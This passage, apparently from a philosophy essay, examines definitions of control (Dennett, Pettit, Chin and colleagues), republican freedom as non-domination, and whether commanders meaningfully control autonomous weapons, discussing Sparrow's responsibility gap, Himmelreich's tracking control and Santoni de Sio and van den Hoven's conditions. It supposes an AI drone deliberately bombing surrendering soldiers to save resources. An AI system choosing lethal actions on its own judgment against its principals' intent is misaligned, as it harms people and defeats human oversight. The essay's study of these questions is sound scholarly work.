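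The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter definition in 1984, which the British card quotes: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. According to the card, this requires the controller to have intentions about the thing and to be able to make it do what the controller intends.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) were dissatisfied that people who warn about losing control to artificial intelligence rarely explain what they would be losing. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, they define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest player doesn't control the lottery, because they can't win it reliably.

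Suppose a woman walks her dog on a ten-metre lead through a park beside a busy road. The dog goes where it likes within those ten metres. If it heads for the road, she locks the lead and the dog stops.

Under the influence-and-direction formula, she controls whether the dog reaches the road but not which trees it sniffs. We can't say whether she controls "the dog" until we specify which aspect of its behaviour matters.

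On a strict reading of Dennett's definition, she does not control the dog, because its normal states include sniffing a particular tree, barking and rolling in mud, and she cannot bring these about at will. A defender of Dennett could reply that only two states matter here, being on the road and being off it. But the lead can only hold the dog back, so if she stood on the grass and wanted the dog on the road, the lead would not get it there. Dennett's "whichever" implies power in both directions, whereas the formula also covers a power that only prevents things.

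This difference matters for weapons, because an operator who can intervene only by pressing a stop button is in the same position as the dog walker. The operator can keep a gun from firing but cannot make it fire. The formula seems closer to ordinary usage here, since most people would say that the woman has her dog under control and that a committee with a veto has some control over what gets built.

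Dennett's definition captures the ability to change one's mind, which the formula can obscure. His later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), contrasts remote control with ballistic trajectories to show that causing something and controlling it are different. A bowler determines where the ball goes, but can do nothing more after letting go. The formula can accommodate this if it specifies a time. At the moment of release the bowler controls, within the limits of her aim, where the ball will end up, because her throw pushes it towards the pins, but she controls nothing about it while it is rolling. It is much harder to say whether control at the moment of release is enough for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

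Chin and colleagues consider the woman in control if she has set herself a goal, such as getting home with an unhurt dog, and can reliably achieve it. They dislike descriptions in which "someone controls something", because this wording hides the setting of goals. She could let the dog run loose in a fenced park and still achieve her goal, even though she would have no influence over what it did there.

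Chin and colleagues' definition is stricter than the formula about reliability. If the dog is strong and the woman can hold it back only six times out of ten, by the formula she still has some control over whether it reaches the road. For Chin and colleagues, what counts as reliable depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal, and beside a busy road six in ten would presumably not be enough.

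They also differ from the formula on who can be a controller. They distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to achieve that goal. A thermostat seems to be part of the system, and the person who turns the dial is the entity. Under the formula, the thermostat controls the temperature too. This difference matters little for a rule about human control, which would have to name people as the controllers anyway.

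The larger difference is that the two definitions answer different questions. Chin and colleagues observe that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Under the formula, he controls his harvest but not his dinner. Chin and colleagues ask whether he is "in control", meaning whether he can get what he wants. That is a sensible way to think about people's lives, but it can miss what a weapons rule is about. A commander who wants a road closed for an hour may reliably get that result whichever lorries a drone destroys. Chin and colleagues could say that she is in control at that level, since they hold that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. A rule about attacks would still have to address control over which lorries are destroyed.

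### Power that nobody uses

An operator on a warship watches an automatic gun shoot down ten incoming missiles. She agrees with every shot and never touches the stop button. The formula may not cover her, because she does nothing. Pettit writes both that the people must "have" influence and that they must "exercise" it, which leaves the question open.

"Influence" is better read as including what A would do if things went differently. If it required action, A would lose control whenever things went well. A driver on a straight, empty road holds the wheel still, and nobody thinks she has lost control of where the car goes. Similarly, the outcome depends on the gun's operator even though she never has to act, because if the gun had turned towards an airliner, she would have pressed the button and stopped it.

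On this reading, some people with a working stop button lack control. Suppose the operator trusts the gun so completely that she has stopped looking at the radar. She could still stop it at any moment, and on Dennett's definition that might be enough for control, at least over stopping it. But if the gun turned towards an airliner, she would not notice, so she would not press the button. The outcome no longer depends on her in the way that control requires. Chin and colleagues would locate the fault in her "control loop" of sensing, deciding and intervening, because she can still decide and intervene but has stopped sensing.

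The same reading explains why knowledge appears in so many definitions of human control. The British card cites Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), which emphasises knowledge, and includes the example of a user who does not know that a device has an off switch. That user lacks control, but someone who knew about the switch would have it. The formula leads to the same conclusion without mentioning knowledge. People who do not know about a switch will press it when they need to only by luck, so the switch gives their influence no direction. A thermostat can work with just a sensor, but people usually need to know what is happening and what their actions will do.

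### Control by several people

The flatmates example shows that a group can have control without a joint plan. Nyholm adds that different people may have different aspects of control, such as understanding a machine, monitoring it and being able to stop it. Chin and colleagues also accept that companies, sports teams and even research communities with no central authority can be controllers.

Saying what "fits" a group is hard when its members disagree. Ingham found a problem of this kind in Pettit's model of democracy, in which a government may choose only policies that comply with every norm all citizens accept. His example has two citizens and three possible policies, x, y and z. The government likes z best, then x, then y.

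At first both citizens accept a norm of equal opportunity, which permits x and y. The second citizen also accepts a norm of merit, which permits only y. Equal opportunity is the only norm they share that excludes anything, so the government cannot choose z. It chooses x, which the second citizen finds unacceptable because of her norm of merit.

The second citizen then drops both norms and adopts a principle of redistribution that permits only x, the government's current policy. As a result, the two citizens no longer share the norm of equal opportunity, and the only norm they still have in common permits all three policies. The government is free to choose z and does so. The second citizen's change of mind has caused the government to replace the policy she now accepts with one she rejects.

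Ingham then proves a general theorem that, in Pettit's model, either the government sometimes responds perversely in this way, or one citizen's attitudes alone determine policy, as a dictator's would.

The result is a problem for Pettit, who wanted citizens to share control over the direction of policy. It is less of a problem for the formula, which describes the case quite well. Like the man waving his hands at the junction, the second citizen has influence over which policy the government adopts, but that influence does not push in a direction that fits her. The two citizens together do control a narrower matter, which is whether the government breaks a norm they both accept. A group can therefore have control even if one member has none over the outcome she cares about. Likewise, a planner, a commander and an operator may together control an attack, but it would not follow that any one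 of them controlled it.

### Control that sometimes fails

Nobody's control is perfect. Wood notes that wind can blow a bullet off course, and that a concept of control requiring fair weather would be odd and unhelpful. The word "pushes" allows for this, because a push can fail. Nyholm calls control more or less "robust" depending on the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver who stays in control of a car in the rain or when tired has more robust control than a poor driver who may manage only on a dry road after a good night's sleep.

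But a record of success doesn't by itself show how much control there is. For that, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a room would be comfortable on 30 days out of 100 without its thermostat, and is comfortable on 90 with it. The thermostat fails on ten days, but it also accounts for 60 comfortable days that would otherwise have been too hot or too cold. A disconnected thermostat in a town so mild that the room is comfortable on 90 days anyway would have the same record, but it would control nothing.

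The formula also has trouble with very small effects. Someone who buys a lottery ticket raises her chance of winning from zero to perhaps one in many millions. Because she has made the outcome she wants more likely, the formula, read literally, implies that she has some control over whether she wins, which sounds wrong. Chin and colleagues avoid this result by requiring reliability. A defender of the formula could accept that she has a tiny amount of control, too small to mention, or could require the effect to be of some minimum size. A minimum would bring the formula closer to the way people speak, but someone would have to set it, and the right level for a heating system is unlikely to be right for a missile.

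## How is control linked to freedom, and whose freedom is at stake?

The influence-and-direction formula correctly implies that a kidnapper controls whether her victim leaves the room, but it does not explain what is wrong with this. Pettit's explanation is that the victim has lost his freedom because someone else controls his choice. He also thinks that control can protect freedom when people control the power they are exposed to.

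### Unfree without interference

Pettit belongs to a "republican" tradition that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Roman writers held that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, because he could do as he liked only as long as the master let him. Pettit calls this domination. One person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will and the other does not control that power, even if it is never used. Freedom, on this view, is "non-domination".

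In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that one can interfere with a person's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misleading the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks without interference, but she still depends on the employer's will.

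Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), compares this view with two older ones. Thomas Hobbes held that people are unfree only if something stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. He thought freedom requires every option to be open, like a row of unlocked doors, whichever one a person prefers. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. A doorkeeper who leaves every door open still has "standby" control, because people get through only as long as he lets them.

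Like a doorkeeper who could stop people but lets them through, the attentive operator of a ship's gun has standby control. The doorkeeper's unused power makes the people walking through unfree, while the operator's keeps the gun under control.

### The key to the drinks cabinet

Interference can also leave a person's freedom intact. The philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017) retells an example of Pettit's in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. A woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. One evening she asks for it and he refuses. He has interfered with her choice, but he has not dominated her, because he is acting on terms that she set.

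Now suppose that he keeps the key because she annoys him, or because he has decided that she is better off sober. The cabinet stays locked for the same 24 hours, but now he dominates her, even if he means well, because his will, not hers, decides when the key comes back.

The example works only if the woman has a check on her friend besides his promise, such as a spare key or the number of a locksmith. As Simpson explains, Pettit requires a check from outside the person who holds the power, and a promise binds the friend only through his own conscience. If he could break it and keep the key for a month, the woman would depend on his honesty as a slave depends on a master's kindness.

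Pettit uses a similar case, in which a friend keeps someone's passport and returns it at a week's notice, to explain how a state could coerce its citizens without dominating them. He admits that the two cases differ. Citizens did not set up the state, no citizen can dictate its terms alone because it has power over many people, and those people have never all agreed on any terms. Pettit replies that states are a legacy of history that nobody imposed, and that a citizen who demanded a special say would be trying to dominate the others. Citizens can reasonably ask for an equal share in controlling the state.

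Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference reject this account of the examples. Jonah Goldwater argues that the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. He also argues that government regulation that seems to leave people free does interfere with them, but protects them from worse interference. On that view, the woman has given up one evening's freedom for something she values more. This reading is plausible for the cabinet but less convincing for the kindly master, since the slave's complaint is about what the master could do tomorrow.

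### What citizens need beyond control

Pettit thinks citizens need more than the bare control in the minimal definition. In his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, he argues that influence over the state must be equally open to all citizens and must give the state a direction that is equally acceptable to all of them. The minimal definition leaves out his three further conditions on that influence, but each matters for freedom.

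Influence has to be "individualized" because a majority might otherwise always outvote the same minority. The people as a whole would then control the state, but members of the minority would live under the majority's will unless they could contest decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

The influence must also be "unconditioned", meaning it cannot depend on the government's goodwill. Imagine a king who grants every popular petition. His subjects' influence pushes his policies in a direction that suits them, so by the formula they control what he does. But if he could stop reading petitions whenever he liked, he would be a kindly master with many slaves. The resistance that Pettit expects of citizens matters here because it would make trouble for a government that stopped listening.

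To keep popular influence "efficacious", Pettit would leave some tasks, such as running elections and setting interest rates, to appointed bodies with a clear brief, because elected officials would be tempted to please their own supporters.

Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for judging how much control is enough. Suppose a planning decision lowers the value of a woman's house. If the system of control works, she can regard the decision as bad luck, like a storm. If she has good reason to think it came from people hostile or indifferent to her interests, the state has too much discretion.

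Adding these conditions does not change the definition of control. The king's subjects have control in the thin sense, but it is too fragile to make them free. So a person can accept a very undemanding definition of control and still be very demanding about which control is worth having. Pettit treats freedom similarly. He first asks whether a theory is about freedom at all, finds that several are, and then asks which of them explains why freedom matters.

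### Can everyone accept the same direction?

The hardest condition to meet is that the state's direction must be acceptable to everyone. Pettit excuses the state from satisfying zealots who demand special treatment. Ingham doubts that this helps much, because even if everyone is willing to live on equal terms, it is unclear why a Christian fundamentalist and a secular liberal, or a hedge fund manager and an assembly-line worker, would accept the same direction.

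Ingham also finds that Pettit lowers the standard for real institutions, requiring the government to respect only the norms that all citizens share. A policy could pass this test even if every citizen rejected it, each on a principle that the others do not hold. Pettit answers that everyone will at least welcome the effect of shared norms on the government. Ingham replies that a student may welcome university rules that limit how a professor marks and still not accept the mark.

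This criticism seems right, and Ingham has also proved that Pettit's model can respond perversely when citizens change their minds. The criticism damages the claim that citizens jointly steer policy, but not the more modest claim that they can keep a government within limits they all recognise. Pettit's later account moves some way towards the modest claim. In his 2019 discussion of passports, he writes of constraints that everyone is ready to accept, and a constraint can be acceptable even if many of the decisions it allows are not.

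### Would the people become the master?

Simpson objects that a people strong enough to control a state would also be strong enough to overpower any individual. So if having power over someone is enough to dominate them, even when it is never used, everyone is unfree under either the state or the people.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. In one version, the first master wants to interfere and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave clearly depends on those two, since either could change her mind and join in. In another version, all three are kind. He argues that the slave is still unfree, because it makes sense for the slave to flatter the masters and only their goodwill protects him.

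He compares this with a Dalit, a member of the group once called "Untouchables", who takes water from a village well that higher castes also use. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely rejected the caste system. The man draws his water without thinking of danger, but only the villagers' own consciences prevent them from attacking him together. By Pettit's standard, they dominate him. Since anyone who lives among other people could face such an alliance, Simpson concludes that nobody can have republican freedom. He thinks freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit's theory does not allow.

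Lovett and Pettit (2019) answer in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a group needs more than numbers to have a power. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they attacked together. But even if two of them secretly wanted to, they could not do it unless each knew of the other's wish and both knew of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, asking around for an accomplice is risky. Lovett and Pettit call such a pair a merely "potential" team. A "capable" team already has the shared awareness and plan it would need, and could act as soon as its members wanted to.

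The people can be a capable team against their government, because citizens know that others will back a protest against serious abuse and civic groups are ready to organise one. But the same citizens would probably condemn anyone who tried to rouse them against a random individual, because the habits that make people defend a constitution also make them unwilling to join a mob.

Lovett and Pettit accept that some groups dominate people in this way. In their example, a Black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate him even if nobody says a word, because they all know that if one of them orders him out, the rest will help.

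That concession limits the reply. It answers Simpson's claim that freedom is impossible for anyone, but the people with most to fear from a majority are often members of a group it already dislikes rather than random individuals, and the majority may need very little coordination to act against them. Lovett and Pettit want governments to make such alliances harder to form. Pettit concludes in 2024 that law cannot secure freedom unless citizens are brave and cooperative, which is close to Simpson's view that freedom needs virtue. The exchange continued with a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

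### The commander, the citizens and the people under attack

None of this work is about weapons, and Pettit's 2024 essay sets international questions aside. Applying this work to autonomous weapons means asking whose freedom human control is supposed to protect. A commander, the citizens in whose name she acts and the people she may attack each have a very different relation to the same strike.

A commander might send a drone to search a valley for an hour while a man is driving a lorry through it. If engineers gave her perfect control, the drone would show her each vehicle, wait for her decision and never miss. The driver would be much more likely to survive if she were careful. But he would be no freer in the republican sense, because he would get through the valley only if she let him.

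The commander's good character does not change this. Pettit argues that even a virtuous ruler dominates people, because virtue can fail, and the same would apply to a virtuous officer. The driver does not have to know about the drone either, because in Pettit's theory people can be under another's power without being aware of it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny prefers the ideal of freedom from "subordination", which, as Pettit describes it, can arise only between individual people in a genuine relationship, at least one of whom registers the difference in power. By that standard, the commander might not subordinate a driver whom she has never met and who has never heard of her. Pettit's theory fits the case better, because the driver's complaint is about what she can do to him.

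Better control can even put people more fully under someone's will. Once a navy has laid a sea mine, nobody decides which ship it will sink. If an attentive officer, rather than a sensor, decided when to detonate the mine, fishing boats would be much safer, but every crew would need her permission to pass. Most crews would gladly accept this. Their safety is an excellent reason to want an operator's control, but it is a separate reason from freedom.

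The driver would be less subject to the commander if she faced a check outside her own control. He cannot impose one, since he has no vote in her country and no access to its courts. Lovett and Pettit note that some republicans would accept control by others who make common cause with the person at risk, or by well-designed legal constraints. International humanitarian law could provide some of this control on behalf of civilians if independent investigators and courts enforced it. If the commander's own side interprets the law and investigates every breach, the protection is closer to self-restraint. Enemy soldiers gain less, because the law permits attacks on them.

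The theory applies most directly to the commander's fellow citizens. A state strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to dominate them, and much of its strength lies in its armed forces. Citizens' own freedom therefore gives them a reason to control when the state uses force, which weapons it buys and what orders it may give. They might do this through elections, budgets, courts and a free press. Ingham's criticism is less of a problem here, because people who disagree about every foreign war may still agree that the army must not turn its weapons on them.

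Autonomous weapons could weaken this protection. By Lovett and Pettit's reasoning, a general who wanted to seize a city would need a capable team, perhaps thousands of soldiers who were each willing to take part and knew that the others were too. With enough machines, he would need far fewer. A rule that required a human operator for every strike would make some of those people necessary again, and they could refuse. But the protection would come from their number and independence, so a single loyal officer in charge of ten thousand weapons would provide none, however well he controlled them.

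Operators can also help citizens control what happens on the battlefield, since a parliament's restrictions achieve little if weapons are used in ways that violate them. An officer who approves each strike can apply those restrictions, but a drone that reliably stays within limits set by law might serve the same purpose. The argument from freedom therefore supports public control of armed force directly, and supports an operator's control of each strike only where that helps the public keep its control.

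### Fixed rules in place of discretion

There is also a republican case for taking decisions away from officials. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) discuss the administration of law, such as automatic traffic fines, bail decisions and tax inspections. They argue that an official with discretion has a small version of the master's power. In many places the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", and because the standard is vague, courts often defer to the officer. A person who might be searched then depends on the officer's judgment and has a reason to be deferential.

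An automated system has no will of its own, so by Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to everybody, and nobody needs to flatter it. If the rule is public, people can also plan their lives around it.

One objection is that the system may simply carry out its designer's will. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for a bank that uses software to decide on loans, because customers do not choose the bankers and cannot contest the result. They think automation reduces domination if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it relies only on factors that everyone can accept. Even without these conditions, they see some gain in settling a rule in advance, because officials can no longer decide each case as they please.

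Pettit had considered and rejected a state run by a robot with no will of its own. He doubted that a robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed. He also asked who would install it and how anyone could later question the decision to keep it. Without an answer, later generations would live under the will of those who introduced it. This is a strong objection to handing over a whole government, but a weaker one to automatic speeding fines, because a parliament can abolish them.

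Sparks and Jayaram argue that people can blame a judge, who may feel the blame, but can only criticise an automated decision, because it makes no sense to resent one. They suggest that this exposure to blame may be a necessary part of a community of equals, though they are not sure.

Applied to weapons, their main argument suggests that more human judgment does not always mean more freedom. At a checkpoint where a nervous soldier decides which cars to fire on, drivers' lives depend on the soldier's mood. If an automatic gun instead fires on any car that passes a marked line, drivers know exactly what to avoid.

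But few uses of autonomous weapons resemble that second checkpoint. An army has good reason to keep its target profiles secret, because an enemy who knew them could disguise its vehicles. People in the area therefore cannot plan around the rule, and they usually have no say in choosing it. A strike also cannot be undone, whereas a driver who is wrongly fined can appeal and get the money back. The searching drone still leaves the commander a great deal of discretion. Its rule is fixed once it is in the air, but the commander has already decided which valley it will search, at what hour and for which type of vehicle.

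## Can a commander control a weapon that chooses its own targets?

The commander who sends a drone to search a valley does not choose which vehicle it hits and cannot call it back. Some philosophers conclude that nobody controls the strike, so nobody can fairly be held responsible if it goes wrong. Others think she has enough control, but they disagree about what she controls.

### The responsibility-gap argument

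Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) contains the classic version of the argument. A drone with sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The drone understands the situation and acts deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when a drone does it.

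Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are to blame. If they warned the army that the drone might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

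Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks an autonomous weapon differs from an inaccurate gun because the orders it receives influence its actions without determining them. The more the choice of targets is the weapon's own, the less fair it is to punish an officer for that choice.

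That leaves the machine. Punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this condition.

He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders do not control but are too young to bear responsibility for them. The difficulty is not that children are unpredictable, since a child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

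Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army that cannot meet this condition treats its enemies like vermin and leaves their relatives without an explanation. Accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he would rule out a weapon that typically does so. Using such a weapon is unfair to the people it may kill if nobody answers for their deaths, but it would also be unfair to make the commanding officer answer for something she did not control.

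Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link.

The argument applies to fewer weapons than it may seem to. Sparrow describes LOCAAS, an American design that would search an area of 33 square miles and choose its target and its warhead setting, but he concludes that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. The searching drone, which looks for one type of vehicle, is much closer to LOCAAS than to a machine that decides that keeping prisoners would take too many resources, so by Sparrow's reasoning its commander probably remains responsible.

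His critics can also use the comparison with child soldiers. Most people hold the adults who send children into battle responsible for what the children do, and blame them more because the children cannot bear the responsibility. Someone who creates a dangerous situation may be responsible for it without controlling each choice that follows.

### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility gaps would be a serious problem and that people are responsible only for what they control. But he denies that the commander lacks control. On his account, which he calls "robust tracking control", she controls whether something happens if there is an order she can give that meets two conditions:

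- if she gave the order, the thing would happen in all relevantly similar situations
- if she did not give the order, the thing would not happen in any relevantly similar situation

An "order" here is any way of giving the weapon its task. Himmelreich does not say how to decide which situations are relevantly similar. He offers the two conditions as sufficient but not necessary for control, so a commander who doesn't meet them might still have control in some other sense.

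In Himmelreich's simplest case, a commander orders a weapon to bomb an enemy compound at a specific time. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound if she gave the order, and the compound would not be bombed if she didn't. She therefore controls whether the bombing happens, even though a machine carries it out. Himmelreich assumes that no other commander is in charge of the same area. If a colleague would have bombed the compound anyway, the second condition would fail, but it would be odd to say that she had no control over an attack she ordered. Treating the two conditions as sufficient for control, but not necessary, avoids that result.

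In the next case, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no contact during the mission. It finds a legitimate target and bombs it. In a similar situation it might have bombed something else, or nothing, so this strike does not depend on her order in the way the conditions require. Himmelreich concludes that she does not control which target the weapon hits. She does control a broader outcome, that the weapon goes out and hits either some target or none.

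The outcome Himmelreich describes, that the weapon "hits some target or hits none", is too broad because it covers everything that could happen after a launch. Controlling that outcome is the same as controlling whether the weapon takes off, and Sparrow never denied that a commander can do that.

His claim that the commander also controls a risk is stronger. Suppose the drone has no chance of destroying a civilian lorry if it stays on the ground, a one in a hundred chance if she sends it over a military road at three in the morning, and a one in five chance if she sends it over a market road at noon. By choosing between these orders, she makes a specific harm more or less likely. A soldier whose only job is to press the launch button at a set time controls the launch but has no such choice. The commander therefore controls more than the launch, provided she can choose between different orders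 and knows roughly how their risks compare.

Himmelreich's two conditions for control do not include the commander's knowledge or aims. If a fault meant that her order always sent the drone crashing into her own barracks, both conditions would still be met. Under Pettit's influence-and-direction formula, she would not have control, because the result does not fit her aims.

How much she controls also depends on what is in the valley. If the valley is full of tanks and the drone is good at finding them, the drone would hit a tank in every similar situation, so she controls whether it destroys one. If a tank passes through only one day in ten, her order does not ensure that the drone destroys one, and the conditions do not show that she controls whether it does.

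Himmelreich argues that control over a risk can make someone responsible. He imagines a killer who has two people at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which one dies, but he is clearly responsible. In another example, a mountain rescue commander orders a dangerous rescue, and both the injured climber and one rescuer die. She may not deserve blame, but people can ask her to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps she should apologise.

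Himmelreich, then, often uses "responsible" to mean answerable. Whether a commander also deserves blame depends on factors such as the evidence she had and the duties of her role. In his view, she is, strictly speaking, responsible for taking the risk that the weapon would bomb surrendering soldiers, not for the bombing itself.

The dead soldiers' relatives would at least learn which commander sent the weapon and why she thought the risk was worth taking. The relatives of someone killed by a stray shell get much the same explanation, and Sparrow accepts it in that case. The explanation is still less than he asks for, because nobody decided to kill these particular soldiers.

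The commander must also have been able to foresee the harm. Himmelreich thinks this condition is easy to meet, since everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. He extends the point to machines that form bad intentions of their own, but the argument is weaker there. An officer may know that weapons sometimes go wrong and still have no reason to expect one that has passed every test to attack prisoners deliberately.

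### Tracking and tracing

Other philosophers think people can be responsible for things they don't control at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Her responsibility "traces" back to that choice. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base one of their two necessary conditions for meaningful human control on this idea.

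One account of meaningful human control starts from the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help and recognise that he ought to go out, but be unable to do it because his decision-making does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's.

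Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both parts of the theory to cover people and machines together.

The "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The term comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. For example, a program for telling wolves from huskies in photographs failed to track the difference between the animals, because researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It gave good results because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

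A weapon system that properly tracks its users' reasons would detect any children at the target and change its behaviour because their presence matters to the users. If the "children" turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the users' reasons might change, and the system would have to adjust again.

The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them, or otherwise react to them, for those effects. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the army will answer for its use. The commanders know that they will have to answer for it, but they overestimate the weapon because they were poorly trained. Nobody intends misuse, but no single person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility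 for it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

They think that current weapons that started attacks without supervision in unstructured settings, such as modern battlefields, would fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the legal reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality. These weapons also cannot reliably tell an uninvolved civilian from one who seems to have joined an armed resistance.

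Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders would meet the tracing condition either. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon: its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators have been trained. Requiring commanders to assess all this does not make them able to do it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the suggestion that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough to keep any future weapon under control.

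They do agree that control does not require a person to be near the weapon or to act just before it fires, and they accept that future weapons might pass both tests. People can make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on a road closed to them. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot recognise civilians might pass in a stretch of sea that contains only warships.

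The definition is less clear about whose reasons the system has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it follows her reasons, bad as they are, and she is plainly culpable. That seems right about control. But if the "relevant" reasons are the ones the law gives her, the weapon fails to track them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, so two people could agree on the definition and on every fact about a weapon but disagree about whether anyone controls it.

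Wood (2026) objects that people control many things that cannot track moral reasons. He imagines an office thermostat that learns how warm he feels and cools the room when he wears a thick sweater. When a colleague with a medical condition comes to a meeting, the room is too cold for him. The thermostat had no information about the colleague's condition, but Wood was still in control of the thermostat. He forgot to take his colleague into account. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, because people, not weapons, are expected to make decisions.

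A defender could reply that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are describing the kind of control that makes people morally responsible, which is more than ordinary control. But Wood would be responsible for his colleague's discomfort too, even though the thermostat tracked none of the relevant moral reasons. The example suggests that responsibility does not always need tracking either.

### When reasons do not settle the choice

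Tracking also assumes that human reasons determine which option to choose. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often do not. For example, someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may have good reasons for each, without either being better or the two being exactly equal. More information would not necessarily settle the choice.

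Kozlovski gives a military example, though not one about choosing targets, in which soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages and poor conditions. Their officer could negotiate or punish them harshly, and considerations such as justice, deterrence and reconciliation support different responses. Kozlovski finds it absurd to think that software could calculate the best response by assigning a number to each consideration, because more than one response is defensible and no calculation could reveal a best one.

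Some supporters of the tracking condition propose ranking conflicting reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. In an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a self-driving car lets its passenger take the wheel because she wants to, then takes back control when she fails to slow down for an obstruction. The more general aim of safety overrides her wish to drive. Kozlovski replies that such a ranking needs a common measure, which many reasons lack. He also considers a proposal to track only good reasons, but the reasons that leave a choice open are often good ones.

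Suppose a drone searching for targets has one warhead and finds two enemy vehicles of the right type. One carries ammunition that the enemy will use tonight, and the other carries equipment that will matter more next week. Two careful officers might choose differently without either making a mistake. The commander's reasons rule out many things the drone could do, but they don't determine which of these vehicles it should hit.

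A supporter of tracking could say that the drone remains under control as long as it does nothing that those reasons rule out. That is plausible, but it gives the commander roughly the same control as in Himmelreich's patrol case, where the commander controls the range of possible strikes but not the choice among them.

The commander could also decide the matter herself before launch by ordering the drone to prefer ammunition. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when reasons don't settle a choice like this one, people can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. If an engineer set the preference years earlier instead, the choice reflects the engineer's judgment, and the commander may not know about it.

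That makes tracing harder too. Kozlovski imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another, citing only the first patient's age. The doctor cannot defend the decision on that basis, because other factors favour the second patient. She needs to know how the system weighed those factors against age. Some writers suggest that systems should make no recommendation when reasons do not settle the choice. A drone could likewise hold its fire in such cases, but if they are common, it would seldom be very useful.

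### Limits set before launch

Wood, who regards some stricter definitions as disguised bans, thinks a commander can control a weapon through the limits she sets before launch. He says a weapon can "extend" its user's will even when nobody can intervene afterward. The user must be competent, which means knowing the weapon well enough to foresee what it is likely to do and to restrict it accordingly.

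Some limits on a weapon are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Within those limits, the user chooses where and when to use the weapon and sets the conditions an object must meet before the weapon attacks it.

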